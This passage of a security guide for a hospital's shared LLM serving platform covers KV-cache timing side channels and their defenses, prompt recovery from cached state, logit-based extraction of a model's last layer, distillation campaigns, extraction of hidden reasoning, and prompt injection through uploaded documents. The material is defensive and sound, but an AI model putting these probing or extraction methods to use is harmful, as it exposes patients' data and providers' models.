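SecurityWeek reports the theft of credentials and other secrets, but no theft of weights. The damage a stolen credential could do depends on what the registry's account may access. If that account can read every model file and request the decryption keys, the attacker can take all the tenants' adapters without access to a GPU. If the account can change which version is marked as current, the attacker can make the serving machines load an old or altered model.

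The operator should require a login for every part of the registry, keep it off the public internet and block it from reaching the metadata service. The registry's account needs read access only to the catalog of names, versions and hashes. Serving machines should fetch the encrypted files with their own short-lived credentials and get the keys from a separate service after attestation. They should accept a version change only if the model's owner has signed it. An attacker who steals the registry's credential would then get a list of models but no usable weights.

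## Protecting requests and the cached state they leave

Protecting the weights does not protect the notes that clerks send to the model, and these live requests are often the most personal data on the platform. Staff removed patients' names from the training set, but a new note still contains the patient's name, date of birth and full history unless the hospital's software removes them first. The serving program has to decrypt the note to answer it, and the note may then share a batch, a GPU and a KV cache with other people's requests.

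*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector for personal information over four public sets of prompts. It flagged 19 to 27% of the prompts in three sets of conversations and 76% in a set of training instructions. The 76% includes prompts that name public figures, so it overstates the harm. For discharge notes, the share would be close to 100%.

The model needs a note for about ten seconds, so the protection can be brief. But serving programs often keep the KV cache long after they have sent the answer.

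### How prefix caching works

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a set of instructions. Reusing the KV cache for that text is called prefix caching. In vLLM, it works like this:

1. The program divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens.
2. It computes a hash for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash.
3. It looks up the hashes in order and stops at the first one that isn't in the cache.
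4. It reuses the stored keys and values up to that point and computes the rest.

As a formula, with H as the hash function:

h₀ = H(first 16 tokens)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next 16 tokens)

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so a match on the fifth block means the first 80 tokens are identical. The program can't reuse a matching passage from the middle of a prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it.

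Reusing cached state shortens the wait for the first token. In Addagada (2026), *Governing the KV Cache*, a 7-billion-parameter model took 149.6 milliseconds to start answering when it had to process 2,119 tokens of shared text, and 32.8 milliseconds when that text was in the cache.

The hospital can reuse a fifth of every prompt if 1,000 tokens of instructions come before each 4,000-token note, but almost nothing if the note comes first.

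### What a fast answer reveals

If tenants share a cache, the first token of a response arrives sooner when somebody has recently sent the same text. An attacker can therefore send a guess, called a probe, and time the response.

Guessing unknown text this way is hard because, as Addagada calculates, one 16-token block has about 10⁸³ possible contents. But the hospital's software probably puts every note into the same form, with the patient's name and date of birth in fixed places. An attacker who knows the form and those two details can fill it in and check with a single request whether the hospital has just treated that patient. The request has to match the note exactly to the end of a block, and the attacker gets only one try because the request itself puts the text into the cache.

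Attackers can also reconstruct text piece by piece, though this takes more work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that succeeded 89 to 99% of the time and needed roughly 110 to 310 requests per token.

Some services report how many of a request's tokens came from the cache, or charge less for those tokens, so an attacker can detect cache hits without measuring response times. A defense has to cover this usage and billing information too.

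### How services narrowed sharing

Chenchen Gu and colleagues compared response times at 17 commercial services, with 250 samples per test, and found that 7 shared cached text between users (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). Sun and Xiao report in *Isonomy* (2026) that providers have since restricted sharing to a single account or part of one. The table combines the limits that Pennas and colleagues list with details from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and from Google Cloud.

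| Service | Who shares a cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization | 5 to 60 minutes |
| Anthropic | One workspace within an organization | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Not disclosed |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | One project | 1 minute to 30 days |
| vLLM, run by the operator itself | Everyone, by default | Until the program needs the memory |

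The last row matters most to an operator that runs its own models. After researchers registered the timing leak as a vulnerability in 2025, vLLM added a salt, a value that goes into the first block's hash if the operator turns the feature on. Two hospitals with different salts get different hashes for the same text, so neither can reuse the other's cached entries.

Account limits also fail to keep the hospitals' caches separate if the operator buys answers from a commercial service through a single account, because the service then treats all ten hospitals as one customer. The operator should open a separate workspace or project for each hospital, or pass on a separate salt for each if the service accepts one.

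Users of one account may not all deserve the same trust. Sun and Xiao point out that a stolen access key lets a thief probe its owner's prompts. An AI agent handling private data could also send probes if it follows instructions hidden in a malicious document.

### What separate caches cost

Giving each tenant a separate cache is the simplest defense, but it reduces performance more when tenants have more text in common. Chu and colleagues found that it lengthened the wait for the first token by 2 to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter one. In Sun and Xiao's tests, separating caches by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing when users mostly continued their own conversations, but only 80.2% when different accounts often sent the same documents.

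The hospital loses almost nothing by keeping its cache separate. Its adapter changes the model's value matrices, so the cached numbers for a given text differ from those that another hospital's adapter would produce. Mixing them up would produce wrong answers, so a correct program has to keep them apart anyway. Separation prevents useful sharing only when tenants use exactly the same weights.

For those tenants, Addagada proposes adding the salt at the first block that contains personal text. Everyone could then share the public instructions while each tenant's notes stayed separate. Addagada estimated from the two timings above, but didn't test, that this would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. vLLM's salt currently applies to the whole prompt. Other tenants could still detect that somebody had used the instructions, which is harmless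 only if the instructions reveal nothing.

### Sharing only some text

SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built, marks every new block as private. A background process then decides whether other tenants may reuse it. Fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model screens the rest, and a large one settles the unclear cases, which are fewer than 8% of requests. SafeKV also keeps watching the blocks it has released:

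reuse diversity = number of different tenants ÷ number of hits

A block that 40 tenants hit 50 times scores 0.8. If two tenants make all 50 hits, it scores 0.04. That pattern looks like probing, and SafeKV can make the block private again.

SafeKV handled 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. In more than 94% of the test periods, an attacker couldn't reliably distinguish cache hits from misses. But the small model's accuracy fell from about 97% on simple prompts to roughly 50% on longer ones where the context made the information sensitive. Discharge notes are long and full of context. The hospital also already knows that every note is private, so it doesn't need a detector that looks for exceptions.

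CacheSolidarity records who created each block, without interpreting the text, and flags the block when a second user reuses it. After that, only the creator can reuse the creator's text beyond the flagged block. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches.

CacheSolidarity acknowledges that its defence doesn't protect the first block of a prompt or stop an attacker whose first guess is right. It estimates that a first guess would succeed for about 3% of prompts. That low rate is reassuring about attackers who have to guess, but it doesn't apply to someone checking for a prompt about a known patient, who already has the right text.

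### Delaying the answer

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache and delays answers once somebody appears to be probing it. An attacker reconstructing text has to try many continuations of the same opening, and Mirage counts them. By default, the first new continuation gets a normal answer, but a second one soon afterwards triggers a delay that makes cache hits take as long as slow misses. The gateway holds back the answer, so the GPU can do other work in the meantime.

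The strongest attack tested recovered 92.4% of its targets without protection and 0.2% with Mirage. Under heavy load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did. But an attacker can check on a known patient with a single request, and Mirage doesn't delay the first one. Mirage also counts requests separately for each logged-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts might get ten undelayed probes.

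Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao published in November 2026, hides the first probe as well. It treats every request as its own group unless users choose to share. When a request hits cached text from outside its group, the gateway works out when the answer would have been ready without the hit, based on which machine would have handled it and how long the queue was. It then holds the answer until a short, random interval after that time.

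Sun and Xiao measure an attacker's success by advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. If hits and misses are equally likely, an attacker with advantage A is right with probability (1 + A) ÷ 2. Isonomy cut the advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, which lowers the attacker's accuracy from as much as 99% to at most 53.5%. For the longest texts, the tests used so few probes that they could have missed an advantage of about 0.2.

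In the mode that predicts release times, Isonomy kept 98.4% of unprotected throughput on the workload where separate caches kept 94.5%, because it still reuses text from every account. However, cache hits waited an average of 0.34 seconds for release. A second mode, which runs substitute work in place of the skipped computation, had lower throughput than separate caches.

| Defense | Result against attacks | Performance | What remains exposed |
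|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches by account | No hits across accounts | 80.2–94.5% of unprotected throughput | Users within the same account |
| SafeKV | Attacker failed in over 94% of test periods | 1.36–2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Text that the detector misjudges |
| CacheSolidarity | About 3% of prompts recoverable on the first guess | Up to 30% lower latency than separate caches | First block, first correct guess |
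| Mirage | At most 0.4% of targets recovered | About 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches | First probe |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | Advantage of at most 0.07 | 97.7–98.4% of unprotected throughput | Effects on other requests in the queue |

The researchers used different models, workloads and measures of success, so a difference of a few percentage points in the table doesn't show that one defense is better than another. The last column is a better basis for choosing.

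### Where the saved time goes

Delaying the probe's own answer may not be enough to hide a cache hit. Serving programs process a limited number of tokens in each step and normally take waiting requests in order, so when a hit reduces the computation one request needs, every request behind it starts earlier. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that with a 1,024-token hit, all 16 requests waiting behind the probe finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

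An attacker can exploit this by sending short requests, called listeners, just before and after the probe. The attacker ignores the probe's answer and counts the steps in which the listeners finish. One reading takes 20 to 176 requests, depending on the length of the text. On a single machine running at up to half its capacity, this method showed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98.

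Hiding only the probe's timing left the listeners with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays reduced the advantage to 0.1 only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time shift, or up to 4.9 seconds per response.

Sun and Xiao also tried the attack on a program that looks up documents before answering. In 85 to 97% of cases, an attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could tell which of four passages the program had retrieved first. If the passages were treatment guidelines, that could reveal an illness. A positive result is weaker evidence when the attacker checks people at random. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, the error rates Sun and Xiao measured imply only that at least 14% of positive results would be correct.

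They then proved a general limit. Suppose no tenant can gain an advantage of more than ε from one probe, and k other accounts use a certain text. The average benefit that a tenant gets from their use of it is then limited:

benefit ≤ R × k × ε

R is the range of whatever the tenant values. If that is waiting time, capped at 2 seconds, and nine other hospitals use the text, an ε of 0.01 allows an average saving of at most 0.18 seconds, and an ε of zero allows none. The proof shows that tenants who stay within their rate limits can't get noticeably faster answers from one another's text without also getting information about it, although the operator may still save energy or computing time. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

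### Why a weaker defense may suffice on large services

Isonomy, by the same two researchers, is consistent with their proof. A tenant whose request hits the cache still waits as if it had missed, and the operator gets the spare capacity. That capacity can shorten other tenants' queues, which listeners can detect. Isonomy is therefore meant for services where customers can't notice one another's load.

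Sun and Xiao tested whether such services exist by sending requests to one smaller model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each test request contained either a very long new prompt or a 64-token one, and they sent other short requests around it. A long prompt adds more work than a cache hit would save, so it should be easier to detect than a hit.

| Service | Advantage from the request's own timing | Advantage from a request sent just after it | Upper limit for the later request |
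|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Google Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The later requests showed no effect beyond measurement noise. By Sun and Xiao's theory, a listener on the routes they tested would have an advantage of at most 0.074 in detecting a hit. Delaying only the request that hits may be enough on these services.

This is probably because a large service spreads requests over many machines. The hospital's platform has only two GPUs, so an attacker's listeners would queue directly behind the probe. The platform's operator should use separate caches, and consider Isonomy only if the platform passes the same test at its quietest time of day.

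### Other traffic makes the signal unreliable

In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured in September how well a probe's own timing separates cache hits from misses on a busy server. The measure was the average timing gap between hits and misses, divided by the spread of the timings. On a live vLLM server, it fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending a steady stream of requests. Increasing the number of programs to four or eight made no clear further difference.

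In another experiment, the signal weakened and then partly recovered as load increased. The AUC was 0.650 without added traffic, 0.531 when other requests overlapped with about 61% of the probe's running time, and 0.574 near full overlap. Bursts of traffic seemed to disturb the timing more than a constant load did. The drop also appeared on a two-GPU vLLM system, while tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

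The listener attack is a good reason not to treat load as a defense, and Abu Bakar doesn't claim that it is one. At a quarter and half of capacity, the probe's own timing gave Sun and Xiao an advantage of only −0.03 to 0.19 for a 1,024-token text, while the listeners still reached at least 0.98. The listener attack weakened at higher loads, mainly because the server had already removed the victim's text from the cache.

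This is a problem for CacheSolidarity, which can switch off its protection when the server is so busy that hits and misses look alike. That test measures only the timing of the request itself. An operator that uses CacheSolidarity should leave the protection on all the time.

### Reading the cached state directly

An intruder who can read the server's memory or finds a copy of the cache on a disk doesn't need a timing attack. The cache contains numbers instead of words, but converting them back can be easy.

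In the first layer of a model like the hospital's, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. The hospital's adapter leaves the key matrix unchanged, so if the base model is published, the intruder can download it and compute the first-layer key for every token in its vocabulary. The table takes up 262 MB for 128,000 tokens, with 1,024 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number. The intruder then corrects each stored key for its position and finds the closest match in the table, which takes 4,000 lookups for a long note.

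Deleting the first layer's keys wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can also recover the text from later layers' keys. Those keys depend on the earlier text too, so the attacker works from the beginning, trying every possible next token and keeping the one whose keys match those in the cache. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) recovered exact prompts one token at a time from hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo et al., 2025) reconstructed prompts from KV caches. These methods generally need the model's weights, so the cache has some protection unless the base model is published. The KV cache should have the same confidentiality rating as the note.

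Data can also leak from memory after a program has finished with it. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips didn't clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD card, a 7-billion-parameter model leaked about 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct its answer accurately. NVIDIA's chips weren't affected, and the other makers released or planned fixes.

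A hardware fix for LeftoverLocals doesn't clear the KV cache, which is in the GPU's main memory and belongs to a serving program that keeps running. When vLLM finishes a request, it leaves the request's cache blocks in place until it needs the space. The hospital's two GPUs have room for about 15 long notes, so during a batch, newer blocks replace each note's blocks after roughly 150 seconds. The last 15 notes of the day could stay there until somebody clears the memory.

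### Rules for requests and caches

Before the request leaves the hospital, the clerk's software should replace the patient's name, date of birth and record number, because the model doesn't need them to choose a billing code. An attacker who knows the patient's real details then can't write a matching probe. The software should also put the fixed instructions first and the note last, and encrypt both so that only the approved serving program can read them.

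The gateway already identifies the hospital from the clerk's login, and it should choose the salt from that login too. Each hospital needs a long random salt that others can't guess. If users within an account don't trust one another, the gateway should hide cached-token counts and discounts from them.

Sun and Xiao cite research on dynamic quantization, in which a program chooses how to round numbers based on the whole batch, so one user's data can affect another's output. The operator should fix the rounding in advance or put only one hospital's requests in each batch. The hospitals' daily turns already keep their requests in separate batches. The turns also prevent one hospital's requests from hitting another's cached data, as long as the operator wipes the memory between turns. A user on another partition of the same GPU may still detect activity.

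**After the answer.** The program should overwrite the note's blocks as soon as it finishes answering, because removing only their hashes from the index stops new hits but leaves the numbers in memory. At 2 TB per second, a common memory speed for data center GPUs, overwriting one note's 1.3 GB takes less than a millisecond, and overwriting a whole GPU's 80 GB takes 40 milliseconds.

Deleting a note's cache early also adds little delay if the clerk sends the same note again. The model has to reprocess about 4,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 70 billion × 4,000 = 560 trillion operations. Two GPUs that together perform 800 trillion operations per second would need 0.7 seconds.

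| Copy | Encryption | When to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Note's blocks in GPU memory | Confidential mode, which may protect them with a firewall instead of encryption | When the answer is complete |
| Instructions' blocks in GPU memory | The same | At the end of the hospital's batch |
| Blocks moved to main memory | The confidential virtual machine's own key | At the same time as the GPU copy |
| Blocks sent to another server | An encrypted connection between servers that have passed attestation | When the receiving server finishes the answer |
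| Blocks moved to disk | A new key for each batch, kept only in protected memory | Avoid for notes; otherwise destroy the key when the batch ends |
| Crash reports and memory snapshots | None, because the operator should turn them off | Never create them |

For blocks on disk, as for patients' notes in backups, destroying the key works only if no copy of it survives.

A chat service needs longer cache lifetimes, because each new message reuses the whole conversation. A reasonable starting point is to keep the cached state for five minutes after the last message and use a separate salt for each conversation. The user still gets nearly all the benefit of caching, and a colleague on the same account can't probe the conversation through cache hits.

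## Protecting predictions, scores and logs

The hospital can overwrite a note's cached keys and values as soon as the model has answered, but the answer, a billing code, has to leave the protected machine so that the clerk who asked for it can use it. Copies of the code usually end up on the screen, in the accounts and in a log. More appear if a manager opens a dashboard of codes by department, if staff save old answers to test the next adapter, or if a cache in front of the model stores whole answers to repeated questions. Any of these copies may later become training data.

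| What a prediction can reveal | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | A summary repeats the patient's history |
| The training data | An answer includes text memorized from another patient's note |
| The weights | Exact scores let an outsider work out part of the model |
| A new fact about a person | A code names an illness that the note doesn't mention |

The last row is easy to overlook. A note may list drugs and test results without naming HIV, and the hospital's software may have removed the patient's name before sending it. The model can still infer the illness, and the accounts system then attaches the diagnosis code to the patient's name. Anyone who can read the accounts can then learn the diagnosis.

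### What detailed scores give away

Suppose a model chooses among four codes, and an employee of an insurer sees its scores for two patients but not their notes:

| | Follow-up visit | HIV care | Asthma | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 55% | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| Patient B | 55% | 1% | 40% | 4% |

If the model returned only a label, both patients would get "follow-up visit" and the employee couldn't tell them apart. Adding the top score wouldn't help, since it is 55% for both, but the full list of scores would. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that codes scored at 40% are right 40% of the time, and that HIV care is the right code for 2% of all patients labeled "follow-up visit". The employee would put the chance of HIV care at 2% for each patient from the label alone, but at 40% for patient A and 1% for patient B from the full list.

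The number of possible answers limits how much one answer can reveal. A single label chosen from four carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. There are 176,851 ways to divide 100 whole percentage points among four labels, so a full set of scores carries up to 17.4 bits. Real answers carry less, because many of those combinations never occur.

Someone who can send requests learns more from scores than from labels alone, because they can change a note one word at a time and see the scores change even when the label stays the same. Exact scores also make membership inference easier.

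Clerks need some measure of confidence to decide which codes to check by hand. The gateway can show them the code and one of three confidence bands, such as "likely", "check" and "unsure". Together, the code and band carry at most 3.6 bits in the four-code example. The accounts need only the code. The exact scores can stay in the hospital's protected area for use in testing.

### Recovering one layer of a production model

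Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used scores to recover model weights in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries.

The last layer turns the model's internal state, a list of *h* numbers, into one raw score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × state

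The matrix W has one row per token and *h* columns. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so every list of logits is a combination of the same few thousand columns. The attack exploits this:

1. The attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and collects the full list of logits for each.
2. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, counts how many of the lists are independent of one another. That number is *h*, the width of the model.
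3. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Commercial services didn't return full lists. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias B to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token R. For a boosted token *i*, with z for logits and y for the log-probabilities that came back:

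zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If B is 10, yᵢ is −2 and y_R is −5, then yᵢ − y_R − B is −7, so the token is normally about 1,100 times less likely than R. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the whole list.

Carlini and colleagues also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer. In a model like the hospital's base model, with 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, the last layer has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total. The attack is mainly a problem for the owner of a private base model. It wouldn't recover any of the hospital's adapter, which leaves the last layer unchanged.

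OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. Refusing requests that both use a bias and ask for log-probabilities raises the attack's cost about tenfold. Removing the bias option is safer, but developers use it to restrict a model's output, for instance to an official list of codes. The hospital restricts the codes inside its own serving program, so its users never need the option. Adding noise to the scores can make them less useful to everyone.

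### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights, by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, needs only ordinary text, and companies routinely use it on their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

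These accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping rivals. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three companies in a joint advisory on distillation, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. That supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the companies making the accusations. OpenAI's attribution of another campaign is weaker. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

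A rate limit on each account does little against campaigns like these. Sixteen million exchanges spread across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could send in a day or two. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and has tightened its checks on educational, research and startup accounts, which copiers exploited most often.

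The hospital's own service is much easier to protect because the hospital knows how many answers it needs. A cap of 600 answers a day leaves room for busy periods. An attacker who used the entire allowance through a stolen login would need 167 days to collect 100,000 answers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is especially useful for training a copy of the model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than models trained on summaries.

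Providers now hide or encrypt the reasoning, but copiers have tried to make the model repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar trick. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks and send the blocks back with each new message so that Claude has the full context. A user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service now returns an error if anything before the block has changed. On several earlier models, the rule applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

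OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements. In OpenAI's internal test, the success rate of extraction fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that copiers now collect 90 to 99% less data. Both companies measured their own defenses, and Anthropic's figure could leave out extraction it failed to detect.

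Honest users pay for some of this protection:

| Control | Effect on copiers | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit per account | Small if they have thousands of accounts | Heavy users have to wait |
| Account checks | Each false account takes more work | Slower sign-up and more personal information to hand over |
| Fewer scores | Makes recovering weights harder, but not copying from text | Less help in deciding which answers to check |
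| Hidden reasoning | Removes the most useful training text | Harder to see why a model went wrong |
| Reasoning tied to an unedited conversation | Blocks a known way to extract it | Developers have to change programs that shorten or edit conversations |
| Blocking suspicious requests | Interrupts collection | Some legitimate requests fail |

O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning because users pay for the reasoning tokens and may need to read them to stop an AI agent before it does damage. This is a serious drawback for agents with broad permissions, but it matters less for a billing code that a clerk can check against the note.

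Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer may still have to pay for a blocked request, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If the hospital bought answers from such a service, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 183 of its 182,500 notes a year were wrongly flagged. The hospital's rate could be higher, because its daily batch of 500 nearly identical prompts about one narrow task looks somewhat like traffic from someone trying to copy a model. The operator should tell the provider about the batch in advance.

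### A court order and an open database

OpenAI normally deletes API outputs after 30 days. In May 2025, a US court overseeing *The New York Times*' copyright case against the company ordered it to preserve all output logs that might be relevant. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats and API outputs.

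OpenAI's duty to keep new data indefinitely ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). An agreement between the parties still required the company to keep the data it already held, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK (MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025)). It also had to keep saving the outputs of certain accounts.

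The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer conversations after removing identifying details. The Decoder (2025) reported that the newspaper had first asked for 120 million, and that OpenAI argued 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers. A magistrate judge refused to reconsider the order, finding the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient (eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*).

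An order like the one in May 2025 would make a short deletion schedule useless to the hospital while the order was in force. A 30-day log of 500 notes a day holds 15,000 notes. If deletion stopped for the 136 days from May 13 to September 26, the log would grow to 83,000 notes.

A log can also leak through a simple mistake. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but someone else may already have read the logs. Encrypting the disk wouldn't have helped, because a database decrypts its contents for anyone whose queries it accepts.

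### Rules for logs

Cutting retention from 30 days to 7 reduces the number of notes in the log from 15,000 to 3,500. Leaving the text out of the log removes them all, and most maintenance doesn't need the text.

| Record | Contents | Keep for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations log | Random request number, time, rounded length, adapter's hash, error code | 90 days | Operator's engineers |
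| Debugging log, normally off | Redacted note, code and exact scores | 7 days | Named hospital staff |
| Billing record | Patient, code and the person who approved it | As long as billing law requires | Hospital's accounts staff |
| Access log | Who opened which record, when and why | One year | Hospital's security staff |

The retention periods are starting points. Ninety days should be enough to investigate an attack that nobody noticed for several weeks. The operations log is safe to keep that long because it contains no patient text, and only the hospital should hold the table that links request numbers to patients.

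**Redaction.** The serving program should remove identifiers and credentials before it writes each log line, because a later cleaning job leaves the original in backups. Redaction is as imperfect here as in the training set, so the debugging log should keep a high confidentiality rating. Dashboards need only totals, and they should hide small ones, because an entry such as "One HIV visit in the eye clinic on Tuesday" could identify a patient.

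**Separate storage.** Each hospital needs its own log store and key. A stolen query credential then exposes only one hospital's logs, and a court order that covers one hospital doesn't force the operator to keep every hospital's logs. The debugging log can use a new key each day, with the hospital destroying each key after a week unless a legal order requires it to keep the data. Copies for evaluation or training should go through the same intake and approval as any new note.

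**Support staff.** An engineer fixing a fault should start with the operations log. If that isn't enough, a hospital employee can approve an hour's access to one request, identified by its number. The engineer should view the record in a tool that doesn't allow downloads. Pasting screenshots or text from the record into a support ticket creates another copy, so tickets should contain only the request number.

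After the 2025 order, many organizations sought zero-retention agreements, under which a provider stores no prompts or answers, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*. The provider then has no logs to leak or hand over, but it also can't reconstruct a wrong answer, so the hospital has to keep whatever it needs for disputes about bills.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

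Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length. Chat services usually stream answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds a constant amount to each piece:

encrypted size = original size + constant

An internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network therefore sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals what a conversation is about. The two Microsoft researchers wrote the question of whether money laundering is legal in 100 different ways. They sent each wording 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings, then tested them on unseen wordings of the money-laundering question.

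The measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant model.

McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,001 is about the topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching 20% of the target conversations. That projection is shaky because the test was too small to show that false alarms are rarer than 1 in 10,000. For three OpenAI models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, which is what a single false alarm in about 2,300 ordinary conversations would cause. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that somebody could search a whole country's traffic without many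 false accusations, although it is strong evidence that the traffic reveals the topic.

The researchers tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defense | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra text in each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake pieces at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

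Grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece. Some other providers declined to act or didn't reply. McDonald and Bar Or think attacks on padded answers are probably impractical with current methods, but they expect attacks to improve with more data.

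Because the hospital doesn't need billing codes streamed, its gateway can wait for the complete answer, pad it to 256 bytes and send it with the rest of the daily batch. Every answer then looks the same on the network, and 500 of them total 128 kB, well within the 1 MB daily budget for outgoing data. A chat service for patients would need to pad its messages and send tokens in larger groups, and would still leak a little information.

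### When software acts on a prediction

An attacker can change a billing code on its way to the accounts program without altering the training set or the weights, so every check on those files will still pass. The accounts program may then send a bill, reject a claim or trigger an audit before anyone looks at the note. If the model's output is free text, it may contain a database command or a link, and a program that runs such text does so with its own permissions. An attacker may also be able to influence what the model writes without intercepting anything, by hiding instructions in an uploaded document.

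The accounts program should therefore treat a prediction as input from a stranger:

1. The serving program signs the request number, the hashes of the note and the adapter, and the code.
2. The accounts program checks the signature and rejects any request number that it has already processed.
3. It accepts only codes from the official list that fit the patient's age and department.
4. It holds unusually expensive bills until a person approves them.

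The signature can't detect a code that was wrong from the start because of poisoned notes or a changed bit in GPU memory. To find those errors, the hospital has to check the codes themselves.

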